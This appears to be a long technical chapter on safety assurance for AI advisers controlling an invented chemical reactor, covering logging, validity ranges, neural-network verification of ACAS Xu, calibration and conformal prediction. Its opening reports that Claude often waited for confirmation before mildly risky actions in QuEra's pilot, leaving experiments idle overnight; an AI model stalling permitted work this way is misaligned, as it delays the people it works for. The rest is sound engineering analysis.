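The reactor's record covers a single set point. The operator knows exactly what will change but has to answer every request, and a slow answer delays the work. According to noze, Claude often waited for confirmation in QuEra's pilot before actions it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle all night.

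An operator could instead approve a sequence of actions, but a sequence can be unacceptable even when each step is acceptable. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an AI assistant for an electron microscope can only combine actions from an approved list, such as focusing or tilting the sample. The News International's *AI electron microscope* reports that when the assistant first attempted tomography, which builds a 3D image from pictures taken at different angles, it changed the scanning direction instead of the sample's orientation. At the reactor, cutting the feed and then increasing it could leave a cool vessel full of reagent, even if each step stayed within the limits. The record for a sequence therefore needs to include conditions to check before every step and a point at which approval for the remaining steps expires.

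QuEra approved a script that restores a laser to its correct frequency after a disturbance. Its quantum computers need lasers at exact frequencies, and an expert takes five to ten minutes to restore one. Claude experimented on a test laser through MHS and wrote the script. QuEra then ran 700 trials, 100 for each of seven kinds of disturbance, and the script succeeded in 695. The hardest cases took about 14 seconds. QuEra attributes all five failures to one condition of the test rig and says the script never reported success when it had failed.

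Claude takes no part when this program runs. Engineers can read it, test it and rely on it to follow the same rules until someone edits it, whereas a model's behavior can change when its supplier updates it. QuEra (2026) says in its announcement that engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. When engineers approve a program like this, the record should identify its exact version, the disturbances and hardware used in the tests, and the person who approved it. Each later run needs only a short entry with the readings, the path the program took and the result.

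If operators approve a script only once, nobody may be watching when a disturbance occurs that the script doesn't cover. QuEra criticises its earlier, hand-written script for handling only the failures its writers had anticipated. Claude's program covers far more cases but is just as fixed. At the reactor, a script might raise the feed by 0.1 kg/min every ten minutes until the rate reached 4.6 kg/min. Operators would approve the script but not each change, so the plant would have moved from advice to limited control on Adelard's scale.

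QuEra kept Claude in the control loop while tuning the laser. Claude tried about 12,500 settings, far more than anyone could approve one by one. People set the bounds, and the system reversed any setting that made the laser lose its frequency. This approach suits a laser because returning to the old setting can restore the old state, but it would not suit the reactor, where closing the valve does not remove the reagent already in the vessel.

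### Time stamps, tampering and replay

Records from different machines are hard to combine if their clocks disagree. Suppose the pump controller shows that a cooling pump stopped at 14:05, and the adviser's server shows that the operator accepted the step at 14:06. The operator seems to have ignored a stopped pump. But if the server's clock is two minutes fast, the operator accepted the step at 14:04, while the pump was still running. All the machines should take their time from one source, and the record should give separate times for the proposal, the decision and the physical change.

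A plant can make later edits visible with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the fingerprint. For record number *n*, the system calculates

*h*ₙ = H(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁),

where H is the hash function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the record before it. If someone later edits record 57, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored one, and repairing that breaks the match at record 58, and so on to the end. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the company should regularly lodge the latest one with an outside body. The chain cannot show that an entry was true when someone made it, nor that every recommendation has an entry. Comparing the records with the valve's own log can reveal feed changes that have none.

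*Replay* means giving the stored inputs to the same version of the adviser and checking whether it produces the same recommendation. It can reveal that a record misstates what the adviser recommended. Replay requires the complete inputs, the settings and the exact model. An outside supplier may have withdrawn that model, and some models give different answers to identical inputs, so the record should also include the original output. A fixed script like QuEra's is much easier to replay. In either case, a perfect match shows only that the record is faithful, because a wrong cooling estimate will lead to the same bad advice when replayed.

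### What the law requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't specify what the logs must record except for remote biometric identification, where they must include the times of each use and the people who verified the result. A company could therefore comply without recording whether an action can be reversed or when it should be stopped. Other articles require providers and users to keep logs for at least six months, which would cover about 100 recommendations at the reactor.

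These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production as such. Article 12 might therefore not apply to the reactor's adviser at all. A standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025.

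### How a record fails

A record can be complete and properly stamped but still useless, and copied default values are probably a common cause. If all 200 of the reactor's records in a year give the uncertainty as 2 °C, in summer and winter and with old and new reagent, the figure probably comes from a template. A reviewer can look for fields that stay the same even when conditions in the plant change.

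Other entries contain limits that no instrument at the reactor can measure, such as "valid while cooling is adequate." Engineers can replace this limit with quantities that sensors read. For example, cooling water flowing at 5 kg/s warms by about 5.5 °C when it carries away 115 kW. A smaller rise at the same flow, with the feed steady at 4.6 kg/min, means that heat or unreacted reagent is building up in the vessel.

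The hardest failure to detect is a field that someone fills in afterwards. An operator who writes the stop condition at the end of the shift already knows that the vessel peaked at 87 °C, and will naturally choose a figure above that. The entry then looks like a limit that the plant stayed within, although no limit existed while the temperature was rising. The software should block acceptance of a recommendation until every field due before the decision is filled in, and then lock those fields. Anyone who finds a mistake later can add a dated correction and leave the original visible.

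## Validity range and boundary conditions

Engineers determine the validity range in the action record by comparing the conditions that the equipment allows, the training data cover and the tests covered. The company can rely on the AI adviser only where all three overlap.

### Three ranges and their overlap

For the invented reactor, the comparison might look like this:

| | Vessel temperature | Feed rate | Unreacted reagent |
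|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment allows | Below 95 °C, where the trip acts | Up to 4.8 kg/min, which gives off the 120 kW that the cooling can remove | Up to 10 kg, the most for which the trip is sufficient |
| Training data cover | 70–90 °C | 2.0–5.0 kg/min | Up to 9 kg |
| Tests covered | 78–85 °C | 3.5–5.0 kg/min, partly on a simulator | Up to 8 kg |
| Overlap | 78–85 °C | 3.5–4.8 kg/min | Up to 8 kg |

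The equipment's range would be the same without the AI. The training data show which situations the model had examples of, but it may not have learned the right response from them. Only the tests compare its recommendations with a known good answer. However, tests can go beyond what the plant can do, as the simulator did here at 5.0 kg/min, so passing a test does not make a feed rate safe.

Adelard advises that training data should match the real task, both in the kinds of case and in how common each kind is. Test data may have a different mix. At the reactor, the tests should include many more cooling failures than occur in a normal year.

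Validity ranges should cover changes as well as steady states. Plant records might contain hundreds of hours at 4.6 kg/min but no case in which an operator went there from 4.0 in a single step. The adviser would then have evidence about running at 4.6 kg/min but none about making that step.

### Checking combinations of conditions

Two ordinary values can make an unusual pair, so a range for each quantity is still not enough. Suppose the temperatures in the training data average 80 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the feed rates average 3.5 kg/min with a standard deviation of 0.6 kg/min. Suppose also that their correlation is 0.8, because operators fed the reactor faster when it was hot and the reagent reacted quickly.

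Suppose the adviser recommends a feed of 4.6 kg/min with the vessel at 72 °C. The temperature is 2 standard deviations below average and the feed is 1.8 above, so neither is very unusual by itself. But the usual feed at 72 °C was about 2.5 kg/min, with a standard deviation of 0.36, so the recommended feed is nearly six standard deviations too high for that temperature. The hazard analysis also identified this combination as dangerous, because reagent accumulates in a cool vessel.

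The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data, allowing for both the spread of each quantity and the correlation between them. For two quantities, its square is

*d*² = (*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²) / (1 − *ρ*²),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of standard deviations from each average and *ρ* is the correlation. For 72 °C and 4.6 kg/min,

*d*² = (4 + 5.87 + 3.36) / 0.36 ≈ 37.

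For the actual recommendation, at 82 °C, it is

*d*² = (0.25 − 1.47 + 3.36) / 0.36 ≈ 6.

If the data follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, 99% of points have a squared distance below 9.2. The step passes at 82 °C, just fails at 80 °C with a squared distance of 9.3, and fails by a wide margin at 72 °C. A recommendation can therefore become invalid because the vessel has cooled by two degrees.

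The overlap in the table has the same weakness. Its lowest temperature combined with its highest feed rate, 78 °C and 4.8 kg/min, scores about 19. At 78 °C, the feed rate would have to stay below about 4.3 kg/min to pass. The action record should therefore give the distance and its threshold alongside the three ranges.

With more than two quantities, the calculation uses a table of all their variances and correlations, and the 99% threshold rises to 11.3 for three quantities and 23.2 for ten. The threshold assumes that the data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If the plant ran half the time around 75 °C and half around 85 °C, a point at 80 °C would score close to zero because it is at the centre of the data, even though the plant hardly ever ran there. Engineers can deal with this by treating the two ways of running separately or by measuring the distance to the nearest recorded cases.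 A low score shows only that the conditions are familiar, and the adviser may still have learned the wrong response to them.

### The operational design domain

Makers of self-driving cars and aircraft systems set out the conditions of use in an *operational design domain*, or ODD. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader term, the *operational domain model*, for the scope within which a developer can show that an autonomous system is acceptably safe. The developer must record assumptions about when, where and under what conditions the system will operate.

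An ODD can include conditions that the AI has no input for. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe two ways to write an ODD for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One lists the permitted range of each input to the neural network, such as the distance to the other aircraft. The other adds the weather, the time of day and the pilot's reaction time. They consider the two equivalent for their purpose of reproducing a known table of advice. The difference would matter a great deal at the reactor, because an adviser that receives only temperatures and feed rates has no input for the reagent's strength or the operator's response time.

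The right level of detail depends on what could cause harm. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot whose domain includes "walls". If some walls are translucent, the robot's laser sensor may not detect them, so the description needs to include the material. With too much detail, though, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to analyse. For the reactor, "reagent" is too coarse a description, but listing the batch number on every drum is probably more detail than the analysis needs.

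The true domain in which a system is valid can be irregular. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a tumour-detection system that is valid for patients aged 40–45 and 65–85, because its training data leave out the ages in between. A vehicle may be able to drive through fog only in daytime, with visibility of at least 10 metres and at speeds below 60 mph. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that the system work within a smaller, simpler domain than the true one, to leave a margin for slow or inaccurate sensors. For example, a drone that can fly in winds of 15 km/h might have its limit set at 12 km/h.

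The safety case also needs a separate claim that the system remains sufficiently safe when it leaves its domain. An adviser's validity range can easily lack such a claim. If the vessel cools to 77 °C, outside the valid range, the software can withhold the adviser's recommendations, but someone still has to run the reactor, and that person may have followed those recommendations for months.

No list of conditions will be complete. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) call an environment an open context if nobody can specify it fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. A city street is an open context. A reactor is much less open, so its engineers can come closer to a full list, but a supplier can still change its product without telling them.

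### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The distance threshold is a simple detector of unfamiliar inputs. Other detectors use a neural network's output confidence, its internal values, or the disagreement between several networks trained on the same task. All of them trade false alarms against misses. At the 99% threshold, about 2 of the reactor's 200 recommendations a year would be false alarms if conditions stayed like those in the data. At a 95% threshold, there would be about 10, and the step to 4.6 kg/min at 82 °C would pass only narrowly.

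A detector that examines only the inputs cannot find a shift that leaves them unchanged, whatever its threshold. Suppose a new batch of reagent is 10% stronger, so that each kilogram releases 1,650 kJ. A feed of 4.6 kg/min now gives off 126.5 kW, more than the cooling can remove, but the temperature is still 82 °C when the adviser makes its recommendation and the squared distance is still 6. Scale in the cooling pipes has a similar effect. In both cases, the relation between the feed and the temperature has changed. Comparing the predicted peaks with the actual ones can reveal this, but only after the operator has made some changes.

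A model's own confidence is an unreliable substitute for a defined validity range. Rueß and Burton note that neural networks are usually not robust on inputs they have not seen, and that even small changes to an input can have uncertain effects. A network can therefore be confident when it is wrong. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that uncertainty alone is unlikely to capture every safety-critical situation, and that a robot that defers to people too readily can overwhelm them and cause delays.

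A detector is meant to catch inputs that nobody anticipated, but testers can only try it on unfamiliar inputs they have thought of. If it catches 59 out of 59 randomly chosen cases, the company can claim with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5% of cases of that kind. A test on 59 unusual temperatures, for example, doesn't show whether the detector would catch a change of supplier.

Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to examine what happens as a system approaches the edge of its domain from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside and re-enters. For each case, they consider detection that comes too early or too late, false alarms, misses, and detections that end too soon or last too long. Near an edge, sensor noise can make the detector switch back and forth between "inside" and "outside". To prevent this, the reactor software could withhold recommendations below 78 °C and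 resume them only once the vessel has stayed above 79 °C for ten minutes.

### The ACAS Xu proofs

Tests check only some of the points in a range, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them. Much of the research on such proofs for neural networks has used early prototypes of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system has five possible outputs: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 MB.

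Simulating 1.5 million encounters could not rule out a wrong advisory somewhere between the simulated cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for proofs. Each network has 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once every unit's state is known, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, and a standard solver can search a whole region of inputs for one that violates a given property. But 300 units with two states each have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so Reluplex leaves the states open and splits the problem in two only when it has to. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough. If the search ends without finding a violation, none exists in that region.

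Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One of them, that a network never gives "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, held for all 42 networks they checked. Of their 171 checks, 130 succeeded, 36 found a violation and 5 ran out of time. Thirty-five of the violations concerned a single property, and the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, since the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the other aircraft is far away. The remaining violation was a real disagreement between a network and the table, and they planned to correct it by retraining. The proofs therefore show only that particular statements hold in particular regions.

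A property of a single network output cannot establish whether two aircraft will collide, because that also depends on how they move and on every later advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to check whether the system could reach them. They started with aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no longer separated vertically. They then went back one second at a time, keeping only the earlier positions from which the networks' own advisories would lead to the collision. If a path extended back beyond the system's operating range of 60,760 feet, aircraft following the advisories could go from a normal start to a collision.

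Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the number of cases finite. When they could not prove the rounded system safe, they made the grid finer until they found collisions in the original system as well. These collisions occurred even with perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and another aircraft that only flies straight. With tighter limits on the speed of the aircraft receiving the advice, they could prove the rounded system safe.

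The network in the proof also differs from the one in the aircraft. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their own program's results are not strictly guaranteed because of rounding errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows more generally that a proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the same network on real hardware.

Proof methods have since become much faster. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) gives programs 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu checks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes a method that puts upper and lower bounds on the probability of an unsafe output, instead of only establishing whether one exists. This suits a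 safety case with a numerical target, but the bounds depend on how likely each input is, and so on the quality of the company's data.

Christensen and colleagues run the network on every point of a grid instead of proving it correct. They record the points where it disagrees with the original table and store the correct answers in a smaller table that the software checks first. They tested this on simplified, open-source versions of the collision-avoidance systems. The networks matched the table at 99.65% of grid points for horizontal advice and 97.77% for vertical advice, and the stored corrections brought both to 100%. The combined systems use 4.76 and 222.83 MiB, compared with at least 4 GiB for the table alone.

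The guarantee covers only the grid points. Between them, the software uses the nearest point. The angles on the horizontal grid are nine degrees apart on average. The horizontal version also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, although the official standards cover speeds up to 600 knots, about 1,000 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range would need about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in their version. They present the work as a demonstration of the method, not as a design ready for certification.

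A similar check is feasible for a small, fixed adviser at the reactor. With steps of 0.1 °C, 0.01 kg/min and 0.1 kg of unreacted reagent, the validity range contains about 750,000 combinations, which a computer could check quickly. But the reactor has no table of correct answers. Adelard identifies this lack of a specification as a general problem with current AI applications. The engineers would have to check simpler properties that they can state without such a table, for example that the adviser never recommends more than 4.8 kg/min and never recommends an increase when the unreacted reagent is above a set amount.

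### General-purpose models

The methods described so far suit a model with a few numerical inputs. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, accepts almost any text, and the same plant state can be described in many ways. The company using it usually can't inspect the training data, so one of the three ranges is missing. The model's competence is also uneven. Claude could coordinate Genentech's protein measurement but misread the effects of foam, a failure few people would predict from its success with the measurement.

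An average score can hide poor performance in dangerous conditions. Suppose a model gives acceptable advice in 990 of 1,000 test cases, and all ten mistakes fall among the 20 cases in which a cooling pump is down. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but its accuracy in this dangerous condition is only 50%. Testers should report results separately for each plant condition and include enough cases of each dangerous one. They should also present the same plant state with the readings in a different order or different units. If the recommended feed changes, the validity range should also specify how the readings must be presented.

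*Assured autonomy* (2025) attributes the difficulty to how generative models learn. They produce likely continuations of patterns in their data, but a working plant needs actions that obey hard limits, remain stable when effects are delayed and still work in rare conditions. This is a strong objection to letting such a model control the feed valve. The objection is weaker if the model only gives advice and a conventional program checks it, because the program can enforce the hard limits. But a cap on the feed does not stop a series of permitted changes from making the temperature swing further each time, as can happen when the model reacts to the delayed effects of earlier ones.

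Developers often call their controls on these models "guardrails". The University of York suggested in *New white paper* (2024), which announces its paper on the subject, that this idea may be too simple and that safety engineering can offer more specific ways to control risk. For the reactor, "the model has guardrails against unsafe advice" is too vague to test. A testable claim is "a separate program rejects any feed above 4.8 kg/min and any point with a squared distance above 9.2", because it names the limits and the program that enforces them.

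The tests a system needs depend on its context of use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system where it will be used, with frontier model safety work, which assesses general dangers such as harmful content or evading human control. A model can do well in the second kind of assessment without being tested on any questions about a reactor. The practical course is to narrow the use until the traditional methods apply, with a fixed prompt, a fixed set of readings, a single number as output and one frozen version of the model. The company gives up much of the model's flexibility, but it can then map how the model behaves within the intended use.

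### Checking boundary conditions at the moment of action

A recommendation inside the validity range can still be wrong if something outside the adviser's control has changed. The record already lists the cooling pumps, the coolant temperature and the strength of the reagent. A fuller set of boundary conditions for the step to 4.6 kg/min would include these:

| Condition | If it is false | How to check it |
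|---|---|---|
| Stirrer running | Reagent collects in one part of the vessel, away from the sensor | Speed of the shaft inside the vessel |
| Coolant pumps available | The cooling cannot remove 115 kW | Flow in the coolant pipe |
| At most 6 kg of unreacted reagent | The step could take the vessel outside the tested range | Calculation from feed and temperature records, with occasional laboratory samples |
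| No other controller changing the same valve | Two changes add up or cancel | A software lock that gives one controller at a time the right to move the valve |

Where possible, each check should directly measure the condition it is meant to confirm. A stirrer motor can keep turning after its shaft has broken, and the pump's panel lamp can light when no coolant is flowing. If the liquid were not stirred and 6 kg of reagent reacted in only a tenth of it, that part would heat up by about 30 °C instead of 3 °C.

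Nobody can measure the unreacted reagent continuously, so the plant has to estimate it indirectly. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that detects heavy rain by checking whether its automatic wipers are on the rapid setting. They accept this indirect measure because the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the car's limit. The reactor's calculation should also err on the side of caution, by overestimating the reagent.

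The 6 kg limit on the unreacted amount is lower than the 8 kg in the validity range because it applies before the feed rate is increased. If the reaction speed stays the same, the unreacted amount rises in proportion to the feed rate, so 6 kg at 4.0 kg/min becomes 6.9 kg at 4.6 kg/min. A vessel that starts with 8 kg would end with 9.2 kg, which is outside the range of both the tests and the training data. Since 6 kg is also the normal amount, ordinary variation will block some harmless steps. A starting limit of 6.9 kg would block fewer but leave almost no allowance for error in the calculation.

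The condition about other controllers is easy to overlook because each controller may work correctly by itself. Suppose a separate program that keeps the vessel's level steady has raised the feed from 4.0 to 4.5 kg/min since the adviser's last reading. If the recommendation is "increase by 0.6", the operator will set 5.1 kg/min, which gives off 127.5 kW. "Set to 4.6" avoids that mistake, but the level controller could still raise the feed again a minute later, so the lock has to last as long as the new feed rate depends on it.

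The conditions that a recommendation depends on can change while it waits. For example, a pump could pass a check when the adviser issues its recommendation at 14:02, stop at 14:05, and still be down when the valve moves at 14:07. The software should therefore repeat every check when the operator accepts the recommendation and again immediately before the valve moves, using up-to-date readings. It should treat a missing or outdated reading as a failed check, since a disconnected flow meter gives no evidence that coolant is flowing. If a condition must still hold after the valve moves, its failure also needs to be a stop condition.

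## Stating the uncertainty

A recommendation can pass every check on its validity range and boundary conditions and still predict a temperature that is wrong by a few degrees. The invented reactor's action record allows for this error by giving a predicted peak of 86 °C, correct to within 2 °C in 95% of comparable steps. An operator needs to know what the 2 °C covers and where it came from to judge how far to rely on that prediction.

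### Where the uncertainty comes from

| Source | At the reactor | How engineers can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured state | The sensor is accurate only to 0.5 °C, and nobody measures the unreacted reagent directly | A second sensor; laboratory samples |
| Model | The adviser saw few examples with warm coolant, and a copy trained on slightly different data would recommend 4.4 kg/min | Comparing several trained copies |
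| Forecast of the effect | Steps with identical readings have led to peaks between 85 and 88 °C | Comparing past predictions with results |
| Carrying out the action | The valve delivers 4.7 kg/min when the operator sets 4.6, which adds 2.5 kW | A flow meter on the feed pipe |

Rueß and Burton also list the operating environment as a source of uncertainty, since it can change over time and produce conditions that the designers never specified. An error figure from past steps cannot cover those conditions, so the record also needs the checks for unfamiliar inputs.

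Engineers can measure the combined effect of the four sources in the table by subtracting the predicted peak from the observed peak. The difference includes all four because a real valve, vessel and operator produced the observed peak. A fault that shifts both peaks, such as drift in the control sensor, will not show up in the difference, so the observed peak should come from the trip's own sensor.

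### Why a model's own confidence is not a safety figure

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Testers usually group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the *expected calibration error*, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

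Models that state the same confidence can differ in how often they are right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models 34 questions about charts and tables, each in three variants. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% and was right 97% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated about the same confidence but was right 84% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was right 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 89%.

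ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the *Brier score*, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875, and lower is better. Five of the models did worse than that. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, at 0.105.

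An operator needs a range of temperatures, and language models are often overconfident about ranges too. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) reports that models' ranges for rough numerical estimates often contained the true value much less frequently than the stated confidence implied, even as that confidence rose. Calibration also depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the expected calibration error was 0.12 or 0.13 for the best three models and above 0.4 for several others. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the need for correction varies with the model and the dataset, so a good score on a public test is weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated when advising on a reactor.

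A robot's confidence can also be a poor guide to whether it will finish its task. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Across 22 combinations of model version and task set, all in simulation, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence before moving and actual success rate, ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. In the worst combination, the robot succeeded in 53% of trials. The confidence was calculated from the probabilities the model gave to its next movement, not the probability of finishing the task, so it can stay high even after an irreversible failure. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut the calibration error by up to about 40%, so part of the error came from the wording.

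A language model that advises on the reactor has the same weakness. The probability it gives to the characters "4.6" is the probability that it would write them, not that the vessel will stay below 90 °C. Some tests measure only whether higher uncertainty goes with lower success, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does with a rank correlation. A model could get a perfect score on such a test even if every percentage it stated was too high. Even perfect calibration would not be enough, because an adviser that correctly says it is right 95% of the time does not indicate whether its other answers are wrong by 1 °C or 15 °C.

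### Conformal prediction on the reactor

*Conformal prediction* calculates a bound from the adviser's past errors instead of its stated confidence. Suppose that the 2 °C in the record came from a few early steps, and that the engineers now have 199 completed ones. They have also replaced the provisional stop condition of 89 °C with 90 °C, after a fuller calculation of how the vessel behaves once the feed stops. The method has five steps:

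1. Take the 199 completed steps, all from the same version of the adviser and none from its training data. For each one, subtract the predicted peak from the observed peak. A peak of 87 °C after a prediction of 86 °C gives an error of +1 °C.
2. Sort the errors from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a miss rate *α*, here 5%, and calculate the rank *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *n* is the number of errors. Here *k* = 200 × 0.95 = 190.
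4. Read off the 190th error, which is 3 °C.
5. Add it to the new prediction. The upper bound is 86 + 3 = 89 °C, below the stop condition, so the step can go ahead.

The method works because the new error, when ranked with the 199 old ones from smallest to largest, is equally likely to take any of the 200 places. In 190 of those places, it is no larger than the 190th old error, so the chance that the bound holds is 190/200, or 95%. The errors don't have to follow a normal distribution, and the adviser doesn't have to be good, though a poor adviser gets a wide bound.

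| Rank of the error | Error | Upper bound for a prediction of 86 °C | Chance that the bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100th | 0.1 °C | 86.1 °C | 50% |
| 180th | 2.2 °C | 88.2 °C | 90% |
| 190th | 3.0 °C | 89.0 °C | 95% |
| 196th | 3.8 °C | 89.8 °C | 98% |
| 198th | 5.0 °C | 91.0 °C | 99% |

A company that wanted a 99% bound instead of a 95% bound would have to refuse this step. A 95% bound needs at least 19 past errors, and a 99.9% bound needs 999, or five years of operation.

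### What the bound does not guarantee

At 200 recommendations a year, a 5% miss rate means about 10 misses. A miss means that the peak went more than 3 °C above the prediction. It is not an accident, because the stop condition and the trip are still in place. But the bound cannot support a claim that only 1 recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous.

The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 199 errors that the engineers might have collected. With the set they have, the true miss rate probably lies between about 2% and 8%. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by choosing a stricter rank. At the reactor, using the 196th error would keep the miss rate at or below 5% with 99% confidence. The bound would then be 89.8 °C, just below the stop condition.

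All these figures assume that past and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 200 errors is equally likely. A delivery of stronger reagent breaks this assumption, because later peaks will all be higher than expected from the old errors. Operators can also break it if they rely on the bound to accept steps they used to reject. Only accepted steps produce a peak to compare, so the old errors don't represent these new steps. If an operator halts a step at 90 °C, the recorded peak is lower than it would have been, so the engineers should rank that error above all the others.

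Counting misses can show that something has changed. If the miss rate were still 5%, five or more misses in 20 steps would happen only about once in 400 such runs.

The guarantee also does not hold for each kind of case separately. Nine of the 199 errors are above 3 °C. Suppose that eight of them come from the 40 steps with coolant above 18 °C. The miss rate is then 20% with warm coolant and below 1% otherwise. The engineers can calculate a separate bound for the warm cases, where the rank is 41 × 0.95, rounded up to 39. If the 39th smallest of the 40 errors is 5 °C, the upper bound for the same recommendation becomes 91 °C. This is above the stop condition, so the operator now has to refuse a step that they would have accepted with a bound of 89 °C. The adviser could propose 4.3 kg/min instead, with a predicted peak of 84 °C and a bound of 89 °C. With cool coolant, the bound might be only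 about 2 °C above the prediction.

Splitting the record into groups soon leaves too few errors in each. For language models' estimates, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes dividing each error by the width of the range the model stated instead. Suppose the adviser states a width of 2 °C with cool coolant and 4 °C with warm. If the 190th ratio is 1.25, the margins are 2.5 °C and 5 °C. The model's confidence then affects only where the margin is wider, while past results set its overall size. The guarantee still holds only on average.

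The chance of a miss also grows over a sequence of steps. If the operator raises the feed in six steps of 0.1 kg/min, each with a 5% miss rate, the chance of at least one miss is 26% when the errors are independent. Ren and colleagues treat each whole sequence as one case and calibrate on its worst step. For the reactor, this means calibrating on the largest error from each past sequence.

### The worst-case rule

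The peak temperature is only one of the reactor's constraints. A stricter rule is to act only if every constraint holds for every state that the plant might be in. Or writes each constraint as a quantity *c*ₖ(*a*, *s*) that must not be above zero for action *a* in state *s*. If *U* is the set of states consistent with the evidence, the rule is

max *c*ₖ(*a*, *s*) ≤ 0, taking the maximum over every state *s* in *U* and every constraint *k*.

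Suppose that, for the step to 4.6 kg/min, the upper bound on the peak temperature is 89 °C, the cooling can remove between 116 and 124 kW, and the vessel will hold at most 8 kg of unreacted reagent.

| Constraint | Best estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Peak minus 90 °C | 86 − 90 = −4 | 89 − 90 = −1 |
| Heat given off minus cooling, in kW | 115 − 120 = −5 | 115 − 116 = −1 |
| Peak plus later heating if the cooling fails and the feed stops, minus 100 °C | 86 + 3.5 − 100 = −10.5 | 89 + 4 − 100 = −7 |

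Every worst case is below zero, so the step can go ahead. Now suppose the coolant flow meter is overdue for calibration, and the engineers know only that the cooling removes between 112 and 128 kW. The best estimate is still 120 kW, but the worst case is now 115 − 112 = +3 kW, so the rule forbids the step. The engineers could instead replace the forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. For the cooling constraint, that is a feed of 4.48 kg/min, which gives off 112 kW.

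This rule also blocks some harmless actions. Suppose the predicted peaks for the year's 200 recommendations are spread evenly between 82 and 88 °C. With a margin of 3 °C, the rule blocks the roughly 33 recommendations with predicted peaks above 87 °C. With a margin of 5 °C, it blocks 100. Most of the blocked steps would have stayed below 90 °C. Extra production can therefore cover the cost of better measurements, because a narrower uncertainty range permits more steps at the same level of safety.

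The rule also has to apply to inaction. At 4.0 kg/min the reaction gives off 100 kW, so if the cooling might remove only 95 kW, leaving the feed rate unchanged fails the test and the operator has to reduce it. The rule is only as reliable as the set *U*. If the bound on the peak and the range for the cooling are each wrong 5% of the time, the engineers can be sure only that both are right at least 90% of the time.

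### Refusing and asking for help

An uncertain adviser can withhold its recommendation or ask a person for help. Ren and colleagues developed KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask. They say it was the first use of conformal prediction for planning with a language model.

In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are both on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. The researchers collected 400 scenarios with known correct answers and scored each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option. They then used the same ranking rule as at the reactor to find a cutoff *q*. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If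 only one is left, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

The researchers tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. They compared it with a simpler method, which adds up the model's raw probabilities until the total passes a threshold.

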